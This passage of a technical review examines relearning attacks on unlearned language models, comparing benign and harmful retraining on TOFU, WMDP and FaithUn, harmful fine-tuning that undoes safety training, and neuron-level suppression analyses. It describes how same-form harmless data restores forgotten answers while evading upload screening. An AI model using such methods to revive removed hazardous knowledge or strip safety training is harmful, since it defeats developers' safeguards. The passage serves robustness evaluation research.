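In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026, ICLR 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue that the ordering comes largely from how BLUR runs the test. BLUR trains for a fixed number of passes through each set, so larger sets give the model more updates. It also scores the model only at the end of training, when recovery may already have peaked.

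Yoon and colleagues therefore gave every set the same number of steps within a benchmark: nine for WMDP, 30 for Harry Potter and four for the famous people. They scored the model after each step and kept the highest score. The closest text then lost most of its advantage. The middle level often did nearly as well, and on Harry Potter even the filler did about as well.

Unequal training can't explain every gap in BLUR's results. On WMDP, the model already trained for the same number of steps on the closest text and the college biology, and their ranking depended on when the experimenter measured it, with biology ahead after two steps. Chance inflates the maximum, so keeping it may also narrow the gaps. The re-run removes most of BLUR's support for the idea that the subject drives recovery, but it doesn't establish what does.

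### The same subject or the same kind of sentence?

Yoon and colleagues propose that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. To measure it, they count the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, a number called the Levenshtein distance. Their similarity score is

$$1 - \frac{d}{n},$$

where $d$ is this distance and $n$ is the number of characters in the longer string. Turning "born in Bergen" into "born in Berlin" takes two substitutions in 14 characters, for a score of 0.86. Turning it into "from Bergen" takes six edits, for a score of 0.57, although the meaning barely changes. For two datasets, they average the scores over all pairs of sentences.

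BLUR leaves TOFU out of its retraining tests because relevance is hard to grade when every fact is invented. Yoon and colleagues used TOFU for their main experiment because its regular questions make it easy to vary subject and form separately. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all of TOFU's 200 invented authors and made it forget ten. They tested it on the questions that ask for an author's full name. One of these asks for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date, who is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

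One retraining set held other questions about the same ten authors as the test questions, but in a different form, such as which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in. The second set used the same form as the test questions, asking for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember, such as the one born in Taipei on a given date (Hsiao Yun-Hwa). Similarity to the test questions was 0.2349 for the first set and 0.4513 for the second.

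| Retraining steps | Names recovered, same subject | Names recovered, same form |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

The scores move in steps of ten points, so they are probably based on only ten names, but a difference between none and eight out of ten is very unlikely to be due to chance. Training on the same-form set also recovered more after unlearning with NPO and with SCRUB, and after SCRUB it could restore the forgotten names completely.

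The same-subject result is surprising because the data contain the missing names. The retraining data included the fact that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but the model still couldn't name the author born there. Retraining on the same-form data brought back most of the ten names, even though those data contain none of them.

Yoon and colleagues also applied both kinds of retraining to a model trained on TOFU without the ten authors, a comparison that Yang and colleagues left out. This model never produced any of the names, so the names that returned in the unlearned model must have still been in its weights.

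However, the same-form questions come from the retain set, so the model had seen them before, which could explain some of their effect. Two further experiments used new material. In the first, Yoon and colleagues made the basic Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter trivia, then retrained it on trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its answers about Harry Potter improved greatly, sometimes beyond those of the original model. Retraining on BLUR's text about Harry Potter had little effect, although that text fully or partly answers five of the ten test questions.

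Recovered knowledge alone can't explain a score above the original. The base Llama-2 has no chat training, so training on trivia probably also taught it to answer such questions better. The experimenters report no comparison with a model that never knew the books.

The second experiment used an article about an enzyme from WMDP's biology documents. Yoon and colleagues took the sentences that answered their test questions and replaced the key words with nonsense. Training on these sentences restored almost all of the lost performance after about 24 steps. Training on nonsense questions and answers modelled on the test questions restored much less. This suggests that the data have to resemble the text used for unlearning, and that practice with the test format wasn't the main cause. But the altered sentences still named the enzyme and kept much of the original wording, so they don't separate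 the effects of form and subject as well as the TOFU sets do.

Yoon and colleagues attribute BLUR's ordering largely to sentence form, but the evidence for this is weak. BLUR's closest texts have similarities of 0.19 to 0.23 to the forgotten material, while mock-Latin filler reaches about 0.18 by chance. On Harry Potter, the filler is slightly more similar than the text about wizards. These gaps are at most 0.05, compared with 0.22 between the two TOFU sets.

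### Why the form of an answer could matter

A TOFU answer such as "The author's full name is Xin Lee Williams" consists of a stock phrase and a name. Yoon and colleagues call them the template and the keyword. To see which one unlearning suppressed more, they calculated

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{template}}{L_{keyword}},$$

where each $L$ is the model's average prediction error on that part of the answer. A higher ratio means that the stock phrase has become harder for the model to produce relative to the name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. A likely reason is that many answers share the stock phrase, so every one of them adds to its suppression, while each name appears in far fewer.

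If that is right, the model should produce the name once the stock phrase is already written. Yoon and colleagues tested this by supplying the beginning of the answer, up to the word "is", and letting the model continue. It gave the forgotten name about 90% of the time, without any retraining. Retraining on other authors' names presumably has a similar effect, because it makes the stock phrase probable again and the forgotten name can then follow.

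This is good evidence for TOFU, but it may not apply to FaithUn, whose answers have no stock phrase to suppress. Similar questions might still act as a cue, but the experiment with supplied openings doesn't test that.

The explanation also suggests a remedy. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in many ways, discarded versions that changed the meaning or were too alike, and used the rest for unlearning. The loss ratio then settled near 1, meaning unlearning suppressed the names about as much as the stock phrases. After 50 steps of unlearning with GA, training on the same-form data no longer restored any names. Supplying the beginning of the answer still recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps, but none later. Paraphrases from the much smaller Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well.

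Unlearning with the rephrased forget set also did less damage. ROUGE-L on the authors the model should remember was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after ordinary GA. Both models had lost a lot, but the less damaged one recovered less, so damage can't explain why it resisted recovery.

The test of the remedy was easier than it looks because the retraining data no longer matched what the model had unlearned. Rephrasing the forget set lowered its similarity to the same-form retraining data from 0.4513 to 0.2241, about the level of the same-subject data, which had never brought the forgotten answers back. A harder test would rephrase the questions about other authors in the same new styles and retrain the model on those.

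### A theory of why suppressed answers return

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) offer a more general explanation in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They try to explain why later fine-tuning so easily reverses safety training, and apply the same mathematics to unlearning in an appendix.

They sort a model's possible replies into wanted and unwanted ones and track $S$, the total probability of the wanted replies. For unlearning, the wanted replies are those that don't reveal the forgotten knowledge. Unlearning raises $S$, and relearning lowers it. In a simplified case, with one-word replies and no influence between different prompts, the change in $S$ after a small training step is proportional to

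$$S(1-S)\left[-S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i b_i^2 + \sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i\right].$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of word $i$ among the replies that withhold the answer, $b_i$ is its probability among the replies that reveal it, and $p_i$ is its probability in the training data.

The first two terms in the brackets form the "rebound force", which depends only on the model's current state. Suppose that, when asked where Ilse Varga was born, an unlearned model gives a wrong answer 99% of the time, split equally between "Tromsø" and "Oslo", and the correct answer, "Bergen", 1% of the time. The rebound force is $-0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 1$, or about $-0.49$. Because it is negative, $S$ falls and "Bergen" becomes more likely, even if the training data favour none of the three cities. This happens because training towards other words takes the most probability from the words that are already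 most likely. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over ten cities, the force would be only about $-0.09$.

The last term, the "driving force", is the effect of the training data, and it is negative when the data favour the words in $b$ over those in $a$. In the full theory, another factor measures how much training on one text changes the model's predictions on another. Huang and colleagues suggest that unlearning lowers the total probability of revealing the answer but may leave the pattern of the revealing replies, $b$, intact. Related text could then reinforce that pattern without containing the answer. They cite the "Anthony Mark" experiment as consistent with this, because the pair returned more readily when it had appeared more often.

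Their own experiments concern safety training, harmful behaviour and the sentiment of film reviews. In one, they trained models on safe replies that ranged from a single fixed template to many styles, then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca. Models trained on less varied replies lost their safe behaviour faster. That fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that unlearning on varied questions is harder to reverse, although the two experiments measure different things.

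Huang and colleagues say the theory covers methods that directly change word probabilities, such as GA and NPO, but not RMU, which changes activations. They also limit it to knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning, because the mathematics requires one text's influence on another to keep roughly the same pattern during training, and that doesn't hold for pretraining. The theory could therefore apply to GA on TOFU, but not to any method on FaithUn or WMDP. The experiments also don't measure the two forces directly, which would be impractical in a large model.

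The theory doesn't settle the dispute between BLUR and Yoon and colleagues either. Its equations allow two texts to influence each other because they share a subject or because they share a form. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring that influence in an unlearned model. Yoon and colleagues came close when they compared the weight changes that each TOFU set would cause. Training on the same-form set would move the weights in a direction much closer to that of training on the forgotten answers.

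### What a benign attack with Alpaca can miss

Alpaca doesn't cover the subject of the forgotten questions, and most of it takes a different form. Yang and colleagues' benign scores were mostly no higher than guessing or mismatched answers could produce, perhaps partly because of this choice of data. The TOFU evidence suggests that a tester could make the benign attack harder by retraining the model on questions about the other 198 authors. For FaithUn, the tester could use questions about the mothers and birthplaces of celebrities outside the forget set. Both sets of questions already exist in the benchmarks and don't contain the tested answers.

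On TOFU, such an attack would need a control for style. Counting only exact names, as Yoon and colleagues did, would avoid most of that problem.

Alpaca restored few answers, if any, to the Llama model unlearned with RMU on FaithUn. A poor match between the retraining text and the forgotten material can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary web pages fully restored RMU models on WMDP. The two experiments differ in the models, the retraining text, the amount of training, the learning rates and what the model had to forget. RMU on WMDP disrupts a model's handling of whole subjects, and undoing that one disruption might restore thousands of answers, while FaithUn's forget set consists of a few dozen separate facts. Nobody has tested both kinds of text on both kinds of unlearning, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

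Alpaca is still a reasonable choice for testing whether ordinary instruction training accidentally restores the answers. But a publisher might train a model on hundreds of questions that ask for an author's name, none of them about a forgotten author. Yoon and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning service could screen uploads for forgotten subjects, but would find it much harder to spot harmless data with the same form as the forgotten questions.

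## Why are the two attacks scored separately?

Yang and colleagues report a harmful score and a benign score for every method and don't combine them. The two scores measure different events and tend to be wrong in opposite directions, although a single score would make the methods easier to rank.

The harmful attack represents someone who has part of the forgotten material, and the benign attack represents a customer who adapts a model to an ordinary purpose. The likelihood of a harmful attack depends on what the model had to forget. Few people have private facts about someone who isn't famous, but anyone can buy the Harry Potter novels. A benign attack can happen whenever a customer fine-tunes the model, so its likelihood depends mainly on how the developer releases the model.

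Some researchers mostly set the first event aside. *Unlearning That Lasts* assumes that the attacker doesn't have the exact forget data, because having it would change the privacy question. Its main tests therefore retrain the model on separate real-world facts and on the retain set. The assumption is reasonable if an attack requires the whole forget set, since an attacker who had it would have nothing left to learn. It is less reasonable if the attacker knows a person's birthplace and wants her mother's name, and the harmful attack imitates this situation.

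The word "benign" doesn't always distinguish the two attacks. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* formally requires only that benign data share no examples with the part of the forget set that the tester hopes to recover. Yang and colleagues' harmful attack meets this condition because it trains on one part of the forget set and tests on another.

### Opposite errors and different remedies

The harmful attack can overstate hidden knowledge, through hints or style, and the benign attack can miss it. A high score on the benign attack is therefore better evidence of hidden knowledge than an equally high score on the harmful attack, unless guessing or general repair of the model can explain it. A low score on the harmful attack is better evidence of removal than a low score on the benign attack. Averaging the two scores wouldn't cancel the errors, since nobody knows how large either error is.

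The remedies differ too. If only the harmful attack succeeds, a company that sells fine-tuning can screen customers' uploads for the forgotten material. It would need a record of what it had removed, which is awkward if it removed the material to comply with a deletion request. If harmless data also restore the answers, screening isn't enough, and the company would have to unlearn the material more thoroughly or test every customer's model after fine-tuning.

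A developer that publishes a model's weights can't screen anything, so it needs to act on a high score from either attack before release.

### Two high harmful scores, two different benign scores

On TOFU, the Llama model unlearned with RMU scored 87.97 after the harmful attack at p = 0.1 but 20.33 after the benign attack. Of the six methods tested, RMU had the highest score after the harmful attack and the lowest after the benign attack.

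GA on Qwen also had high harmful scores, 52.63 and 66.67 on FaithUn, but its benign score was 63.64. Part of that benign score may come from Alpaca repairing a damaged model, though the reason makes little difference to a person whose private details return. From the harmful scores alone, a developer could not have known that GA's model was likely to produce the unlearned answers again after ordinary fine-tuning and RMU's was not.

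The two attacks' scores put the methods in a similar order in some experiments but not in others. A rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are the same and about 0 when they are unrelated. Calculated from the published scores at p = 0.1, it is 0.96 for Qwen on FaithUn, 0.36 for Llama on FaithUn and −0.03 for Llama on TOFU. Six or seven methods are too few for a precise correlation, and some of the agreement on Qwen is luck, because the benign scores of RMU, GD and KLUE are within about one point of each other. Still, someone who saw only the Qwen results might conclude that one attack was enough.

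An average would hide the RMU result on TOFU:

$$\frac{87.97 + 20.33}{2} = 54.15.$$

RMU scores 20.33 after harmless fine-tuning and 87.97 after retraining on some of the forgotten facts, an average of about 54. A model that scored about 54 after either kind of retraining would have the same average but pose a different risk. Weighting the scores by how often each event happens doesn't help much. If harmless fine-tuning were 99 times as common, RMU's weighted average would be 0.99 × 20.33 + 0.01 × 87.97, or about 21, and the model would look safe even though an attacker who holds a few of the forgotten facts would still recover nearly everything.

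The two scores are more informative together. In the table below, "high" means clearly above the score a model that never knew the facts would get after the same retraining.

| Harmful score | Benign score | What the pair supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Knowledge probably remained in the weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can restore it | GA on Qwen, with the doubt about general repair |
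| High | Low | Knowledge probably remained in the weights, but the harmless data used didn't release it | RMU on TOFU |
| Low | High | Knowledge probably remained in the weights, and the harmful attack missed it | GA on TOFU in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* |
| Low | Low | The knowledge may be gone, but the model may also be damaged or hide the knowledge in a way that neither attack disturbs | SSIUU on Llama |

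A model can have a low harmful score and a high benign score, although no method in Yang and colleagues' results does. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, other questions about the forgotten authors (a harmful attack) restored none of their names, while questions about remembered authors (a benign attack) restored most of the forgotten authors' names. A tester who ran only the harmful attack, assuming it is always stronger, would have missed this recovery.

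### The same amount of each kind of data

Yang and colleagues' two attacks differ in the amount of data as well as the kind. On TOFU at p = 0.1, the harmful attack uses four examples and the benign attack uses 1,000. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026; first posted May 2025) compared three kinds of data in equal amounts.

The researchers used GA to make Yi-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model, forget scientific abstracts and computer code. After 100 consecutive unlearning requests, its accuracy on the forget set had fallen from 78.90% to zero. They then retrained it on material from the forget set, the retain set or an unrelated dataset. The first column gives the amount of retraining data as a percentage of the size of the forget set, and the others give accuracy on the forget set, in per cent.

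| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

The smallest amount of forget-set data restored most of the original accuracy, while the same amount of harmless data restored almost none. A benign test that used only that amount would have made the model look robust. With ten times as much unrelated data, accuracy reached 65.66%, nearly as high as with a tenth of the forget set. The kind of data therefore greatly affected how quickly the model recovered, but had much less effect on how far it had recovered by the end.

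The forget-set scores appear to cover the whole forget set, including the examples used for retraining, so this column isn't quite a harmful attack in Yang and colleagues' sense. At 10%, this makes little difference, because a model that had learned those examples perfectly and nothing else would score about 10%, far below 67.28%. At 100%, the model has trained on everything in the test, so its score of 79.20% could in principle come entirely from new learning.

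The other two columns are harder to interpret because the model was damaged. Xu and colleagues place it among the models that lost abilities they were meant to keep, along with the forgotten material. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same procedure cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2%. Training on unrelated data may therefore have restored a general ability to predict text and code as well as knowledge of the forgotten documents. A model trained without those documents would help separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include one.

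Xu and colleagues also found a case in which harmless data restored little. They combined GA and a retention term with WAGLE, a technique that limits unlearning to the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In a second run with stronger unlearning, retraining on unrelated data raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", but they deliberately retrained only on harmless data in these runs, after finding in their main experiments that retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored performance. These runs have a low benign score but no harmful score, so the result could belong in either the second or the fourth row of the table of outcomes.

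A harmful score also depends on the amount of data. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) tries to remove deceptive behaviour rather than facts, and it reports relearning separately for four kinds of data:

- exact question-answer pairs from the unlearning data
- pairs built on questions that the model hadn't seen
- the original questions with newly generated deceptive answers
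- related harmless data

One of its models gave flagged answers to only 2.2% and 3.3% of held-out questions in two attacks with ten exact pairs, so a tester who stopped there would have called it robust. With 25 pairs, it gave flagged answers to 88.3%.

### Mixing ratios in harmful fine-tuning

Neither of Yang and colleagues' attacks covers a customer whose data are mostly harmless but include a few forgotten facts. Researchers who study harmful fine-tuning, in which later training undoes a chatbot's safety training, routinely mix harmful and harmless data. In *Lisa*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that a fraction of the examples a customer uploads are harmful. They call this mixing ratio p, the same letter that Yang and colleagues use for the attack share.

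By default, the researchers fine-tune the model on 5,000 examples, of which 500 are harmful. The rest come from an ordinary task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then give the model malicious instructions it hasn't seen and measure the share of its replies that a moderation model classifies as unsafe. This "harmful score" measures how often the model behaves badly, not how much knowledge it has recovered.

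After standard fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, 34.6% of replies were unsafe when all 5,000 examples were harmless, 49.1% when 5% were harmful, and 53.6% when 30% were. Accuracy on film reviews was 95.30% in all three cases, so a customer who checked only the intended task would have missed the drop in safety. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same pattern of falling safety and nearly constant task accuracy.

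The share of unsafe replies doesn't rise in proportion to the share of harmful data. In another of the *Lisa* experiments, 46.2% of replies were unsafe when a tenth of the data were harmful, and 45.5% when all of them were. Accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 94.72% to 16.86%, so the additional harmful data made the attack easier to notice without producing more unsafe replies.

*Booster* (2024), from the same group, uses 1,000 examples by default, of which 100 are harmful. It varies the mixing ratio and the size of the dataset in separate experiments, so some runs contain the same number of harmful examples and different numbers of harmless ones. For standard fine-tuning, the results are:

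| Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Mixing ratio | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 0.10 | 13.6% |
| 50 | 950 | 0.05 | 21.9% |
| 150 | 850 | 0.15 | 49.3% |
| 150 | 1,350 | 0.10 | 63.9% |
| 200 | 800 | 0.20 | 61.7% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.10 | 74.0% |

In each pair of runs with the same number of harmful examples, the run with more harmless data produced more unsafe replies, even though its mixing ratio was lower. Yet when all 1,000 examples were harmless, only 1.3% of replies were unsafe. The model trained on each dataset for 20 passes, so each harmful example was used 20 times, but a larger dataset meant more updates. The extra updates may have strengthened the effect of the harmful examples. A mixing ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the dataset.

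### A tenth of what?

A mixing ratio is the fraction of a dataset that is harmful, so a dataset of 1,000 examples with a mixing ratio of 0.1 has 100 harmful examples and 900 harmless ones. An attack share is the fraction of the forget set used in the attack, so an attack share of 0.1 on a 33-question forget set gives about three forgotten questions and no harmless ones. That forget set is too small to supply the first dataset's 100 harmful examples without repeating or rewording questions.

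Combining three forgotten questions with harmless examples keeps the attack share at about 0.1 but changes the mixing ratio:

| Retraining set | Forgotten examples | Harmless examples | Attack share | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful attack | 3 | 0 | about 0.1 | 1 |
| Small mixed set | 3 | 27 | about 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Large mixed set | 3 | 997 | about 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Benign attack | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

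Yang and colleagues cite both *Lisa* and *Booster*, but they don't mix the data in their own attacks.

No published study appears to have retrained an unlearned language model on a mix of forgotten and harmless examples while varying the ratio. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) does vary a mixing ratio, but in the training data for a classifier that learns to detect from a model's replies whether the model has undergone unlearning. It changes what share of the classifier's training questions concern the forgotten subject, and does not train the unlearned model further.

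### What a mixed test could add

A mixed test could measure how well screening works. The moderation model that Huang, Hu and colleagues used as a filter misses 7.71% of harmful examples. If a filter for forgotten facts missed the same share, it would let through about eight of the 100 forgotten examples in a set that also contained 900 harmless ones. Eight is more than the six or seven that the harmful attack on FaithUn uses at p = 0.3, but neither existing attack tests whether eight examples scattered among 900 harmless ones would still restore other answers.

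Adding harmless data to the forgotten examples might weaken their effect by pulling the weights in other directions. It might also strengthen their effect, as it seems to have done in *Booster*, or disturb part of the suppression that the forgotten examples alone would leave intact. A method could therefore pass both separate tests and still fail a mixed one.

If the two attacks were combined, the cause of any recovery would be harder to identify. The answers might have returned because of the forgotten examples, the harmless ones, the larger number of updates or some combination. If the retraining data didn't help with the tested answers, recovery would still show that knowledge had remained in the weights. But the company wouldn't know whether better screening could have prevented the recovery.

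To find out, a tester could retrain copies of the same unlearned model on the forgotten examples alone, the harmless examples alone and both together, then calculate

$$S_{both} - S_{forgotten} - S_{harmless} + S_{before},$$

where each $S$ is a forgetting score and $S_{before}$ is the score before retraining. To take invented numbers, suppose the scores are 60 with both, 30 with the forgotten examples and 15 with the harmless ones, starting from 0. The combination has then added 15 points beyond the sum of the separate effects. The tester would also have to repeat the smaller runs with more updates, to check that the additional training alone didn't produce the difference.

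FaithUn's forget set is too small for this calculation. It has 20 scored questions, so 15 points is three answers. If the scores were independent, the margin of error on the combined figure would be about 33 points either way. TOFU's largest forget set, with 400 questions about 20 authors, would reduce the margin to about eight points if the tester counted correct answers instead of using ROUGE-L.

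## What inside the model could explain shallow unlearning?

A recovery test can't show how the weights store a recovered answer. Yang and colleagues propose that unlearning leaves the neurons that support an answer intact and causes other neurons, which they call "spurious unlearning neurons", to suppress it. If they are right, further training brings the answer back by disrupting this suppression.

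### Two ways to make an answer less likely

To estimate what a neuron does for an answer, Yang and colleagues multiply its activation by a gradient:

$$A = h \times \frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h}.$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$. A "neuron" here is any single value that the model computes inside its attention or feed-forward modules. The gradient measures how fast the probability changes as the activation rises. The result, called an attribution, is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it suppresses it. The attribution is also a rough estimate of how far the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero.

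Suppose only two neurons determine whether a model says that Ilse Varga was born in Bergen. The supporting neuron has an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 2, so it adds 4 to the score for "Bergen". The suppressing neuron has an activation of 1 and a connection of strength −1, so it subtracts 1. The model converts the total score $s$ into a probability with $P = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so a score of 3 gives 0.95. The gradient for each neuron is its connection strength times $P(1-P)$, where $P(1-P)$ is about 0.045. Each neuron's attribution is its activation times its gradient, which gives 2 × 2 × 0.045, or 0.18, for the supporting neuron and −0.05 for the suppressing neuron.

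Unlearning could lower the score by 4 in either of two ways:

| | Support | Suppression | Probability of "Bergen" | Attribution, supporting neuron | Attribution, suppressing neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +4 | −1 | 0.95 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| Support removed | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Suppression strengthened | +4 | −5 | 0.27 | 0.79 | −0.98 |

The last two models give "Bergen" the same probability, but they should respond differently to further training. If unlearning has strengthened the suppression, almost any training that weakens it will bring "Bergen" back, even if the training data contain nothing about Varga. If unlearning has removed the support, further training has to build a new connection to Bergen specifically, so the data must contain some information about where Varga was born.

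### How support and suppression changed

Yang and colleagues compare each neuron's attributions before and after unlearning. A neuron has a separate attribution at every token (a word or part of a word) in the question. They take the highest as the neuron's positive influence and the lowest as its negative influence, then average the changes over the $n$ examples in the forget set:

$$D^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum\left[\max_k A_k - \max\left(\max_k A'_k,\,0\right)\right], \qquad D^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum\left[\min_k A_k - \min_k A'_k\right].$$

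$A_k$ and $A'_k$ are the attributions at token $k$ before and after unlearning. $D^+$ measures how much positive influence falls, which should be large if unlearning removes knowledge. $D^-$ measures how much negative influence grows, which should be large if unlearning hides knowledge.

The zero in the first formula corrects for over-unlearning. If a neuron goes from 0.18 to −0.10, only the fall from 0.18 to zero counts towards $D^+$, because the rest is new suppression. A second correction sets either measure to zero if it is negative, as $D^+$ is for a neuron that supports the answer more strongly after unlearning. In the Varga example, removing the support gives a $D^+$ of 0.18 and a $D^-$ of 0.15, while strengthening the suppression gives a $D^+$ of 0 and a $D^-$ of 0.94.

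The researchers rank all neurons separately on each measure and add up the values of the top neurons on each list, such as the top 100. On FaithUn, most of the methods increased negative influence much more than they reduced positive influence.

They then compared GD with their own method, SSIUU, module by module in Llama. GD reduced positive influence only in the last layers and strongly increased negative influence. SSIUU reduced positive influence across many modules and increased negative influence much less.

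The suppressing neurons appeared mainly in the query and key parts of the attention modules. Attention moves information between tokens. It compares a "query" computed for one token with "keys" computed for the others, and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. A suppressing neuron there could stop the model from drawing on "Varga" when it generates a birthplace, without changing what it stores about her.

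### Reading answers before the last layer

As a check, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. At each layer, they recorded whether the correct answer or a randomly chosen wrong one had the higher probability. If no trace of the facts remained, the correct answer should have the higher probability about half the time. After GD, it did only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27 of Llama. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

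A score of 20% requires information about the answers, because always picking the less probable of the two options would give the right answer about 80% of the time. If the check covered all 33 or so forget-set questions, guessing would score this low in a given layer less than once in a thousand attempts. This is the paper's clearest sign that GD left information about the answers in the model, but that information could be only a learned avoidance of the correct answers, since GD trains the model against them and not against the wrong ones.

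SSIUU's 50% is consistent with removal, but the lens might also have missed knowledge that was still there. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) reports cases in which unlearning had shifted a model's activations and so hid remaining knowledge from passive measures like this one. The paper's alternative is to copy activations from the unlearned model into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops. The same test is run with activations from a model trained without the forget set. Dividing the first drop by the second estimates how much of the knowledge at that layer unlearning erased. If the unlearned model's activations lower the log-probability by 0.5 and the other model's lower it by 2, unlearning has erased about a quarter.

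On TOFU, the method gave about 0 for the original model and between 0.46 and 0.50 for models that had never seen half of the forget set. Lee and colleagues also tested how well the method separates 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the method scored 0.971 and a version of the logit lens scored 0.927, so the lens is a reasonable tool but not the best available.

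*TULIP* (2026) points out that when activations are copied between models, a receiving model that already knows a fact may complete it in its later layers, even if the copied activations didn't contain it. Lee and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using a comparison model that was never trained on the fact, and counting only the layers where its activations noticeably lower the answer's probability. But this limits the method to facts for which somebody can train such a model, which rules out FaithUn.

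### Attributions after the harmful attack

If retraining works by disturbing the suppressing neurons, attributions should change most in the models that recover most. Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between Llama's attributions before and after the harmful attack at p = 0.1. It was 0.73 for GA, which recovered the most on FaithUn, 0.87 for NPO, which recovered little, and 0.99 for SSIUU, which recovered the least.

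GD doesn't fit the pattern. Its correlation was similar to NPO's, but its harmful score was 48.13, compared with 18.33 for NPO. Yang and colleagues note that GD's attributions varied much more than NPO's. That may matter, but they introduced the correlation as the measure of stability. We should also expect attributions to change when answers do. A model that had relearned the facts from scratch would show new attributions too, so a low correlation doesn't establish that the attack worked by weakening suppression.

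Under GD, both positive and negative attributions grew, often in the same layers, and the harmful attack increased both further. Yang and colleagues describe this as competition between the two directions. It is harder to reconcile with the simple explanation that the supporting neurons stay unchanged while others begin to suppress the answer.

### Could removal look like suppression?

Part of the growth in both directions may come from how the attributions are calculated. The paper does not include the following arithmetic. As a probability approaches 0 or 1, its gradient becomes very small because the probability can't go much further. This shrinks every attribution, whatever the neurons are doing.

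If the supporting neuron in the Varga example had added 6 to the score instead of 4, the original model would have given "Bergen" a probability of 0.993, with attributions of only 0.04 for the supporting neuron and −0.007 for the suppressing neuron. Removing the support completely, without changing the suppressing neuron, would lower the probability to 0.27, as before, and change the suppressing neuron's attribution to −0.20. $D^+$ would then be 0.04 and $D^-$ would be 0.19. By these measures, suppression would have grown almost five times as much as support fell, although the only change was the removal of support.

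Real models have many more neurons, and the size of the effect depends on the model's confidence before and after unlearning, which the paper doesn't report. But the original Llama answered 92% of the forget-set questions correctly, so it may have been very confident about many of them. Calculating the attributions from the score $s$, before the model converts it into a probability, would avoid the problem.

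The correction for over-unlearning also limits $D^+$ more than $D^-$. A neuron's positive influence can fall only to zero, so $D^+$ cannot exceed the original positive influence, but negative influence can grow past that amount. Dividing the fall in positive influence by its original size would show what share was lost, which comparing $D^+$ with $D^-$ does not.

Neither problem easily explains the contrast between GD and SSIUU, since both methods started from the same Llama model and stopped at the same accuracy. But two models with equal accuracy can differ in confidence.

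The finding about queries and keys has a separate weakness. *AtP* (2024) finds that a closely related shortcut, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing an activation, misses many real effects, especially at queries and keys. This happens because attention saturates. When a token already gets almost all of the attention, or almost none, a small change in a query or key makes hardly any difference, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change could still redirect the attention entirely. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that an attention weight of $\alpha$ becomes large only after the underlying score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is roughly 7 for a weight of 0.001.

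Saturation alone would make attributions too small, but it wouldn't make suppressing neurons appear where there are none. However, if unlearning made the model's attention less concentrated, influences that the gradient had previously missed would show up and look new. The suppressing neurons appeared mostly in the modules where the estimate is least reliable, so it is less certain where they are than that they exist.

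Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on a single attribution method. They say the other methods they considered can't assign negative influence to individual neurons, and they call for better ones.

### Switching the suppressing neurons off

A direct test would find the neurons whose negative influence grew most, set them to zero or to their original activations, and ask the forgotten questions again without retraining the model. If these neurons suppress the answers, the answers should return. Choosing the neurons using half of the forgotten facts and testing on the other half would guard against picking neurons that matter only by chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

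No published study appears to have tested directly whether the neurons that Yang and colleagues identify matter causally. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) note in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that researchers rarely run such tests on the parts of a model that attribution scores pick out.

The experiment has worked for ordinary fine-tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), models lost an earlier ability, such as counting a particular symbol, after training on a new task. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved performance on the old task and reduced it on the new one. The researchers describe these neurons as a "wrapper" around the surviving ability. They saw this after fine-tuning with a small learning rate. Yang and colleagues used the lowest rate that would reach the forgetting threshold, which may make wrappers more likely in their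 models too.

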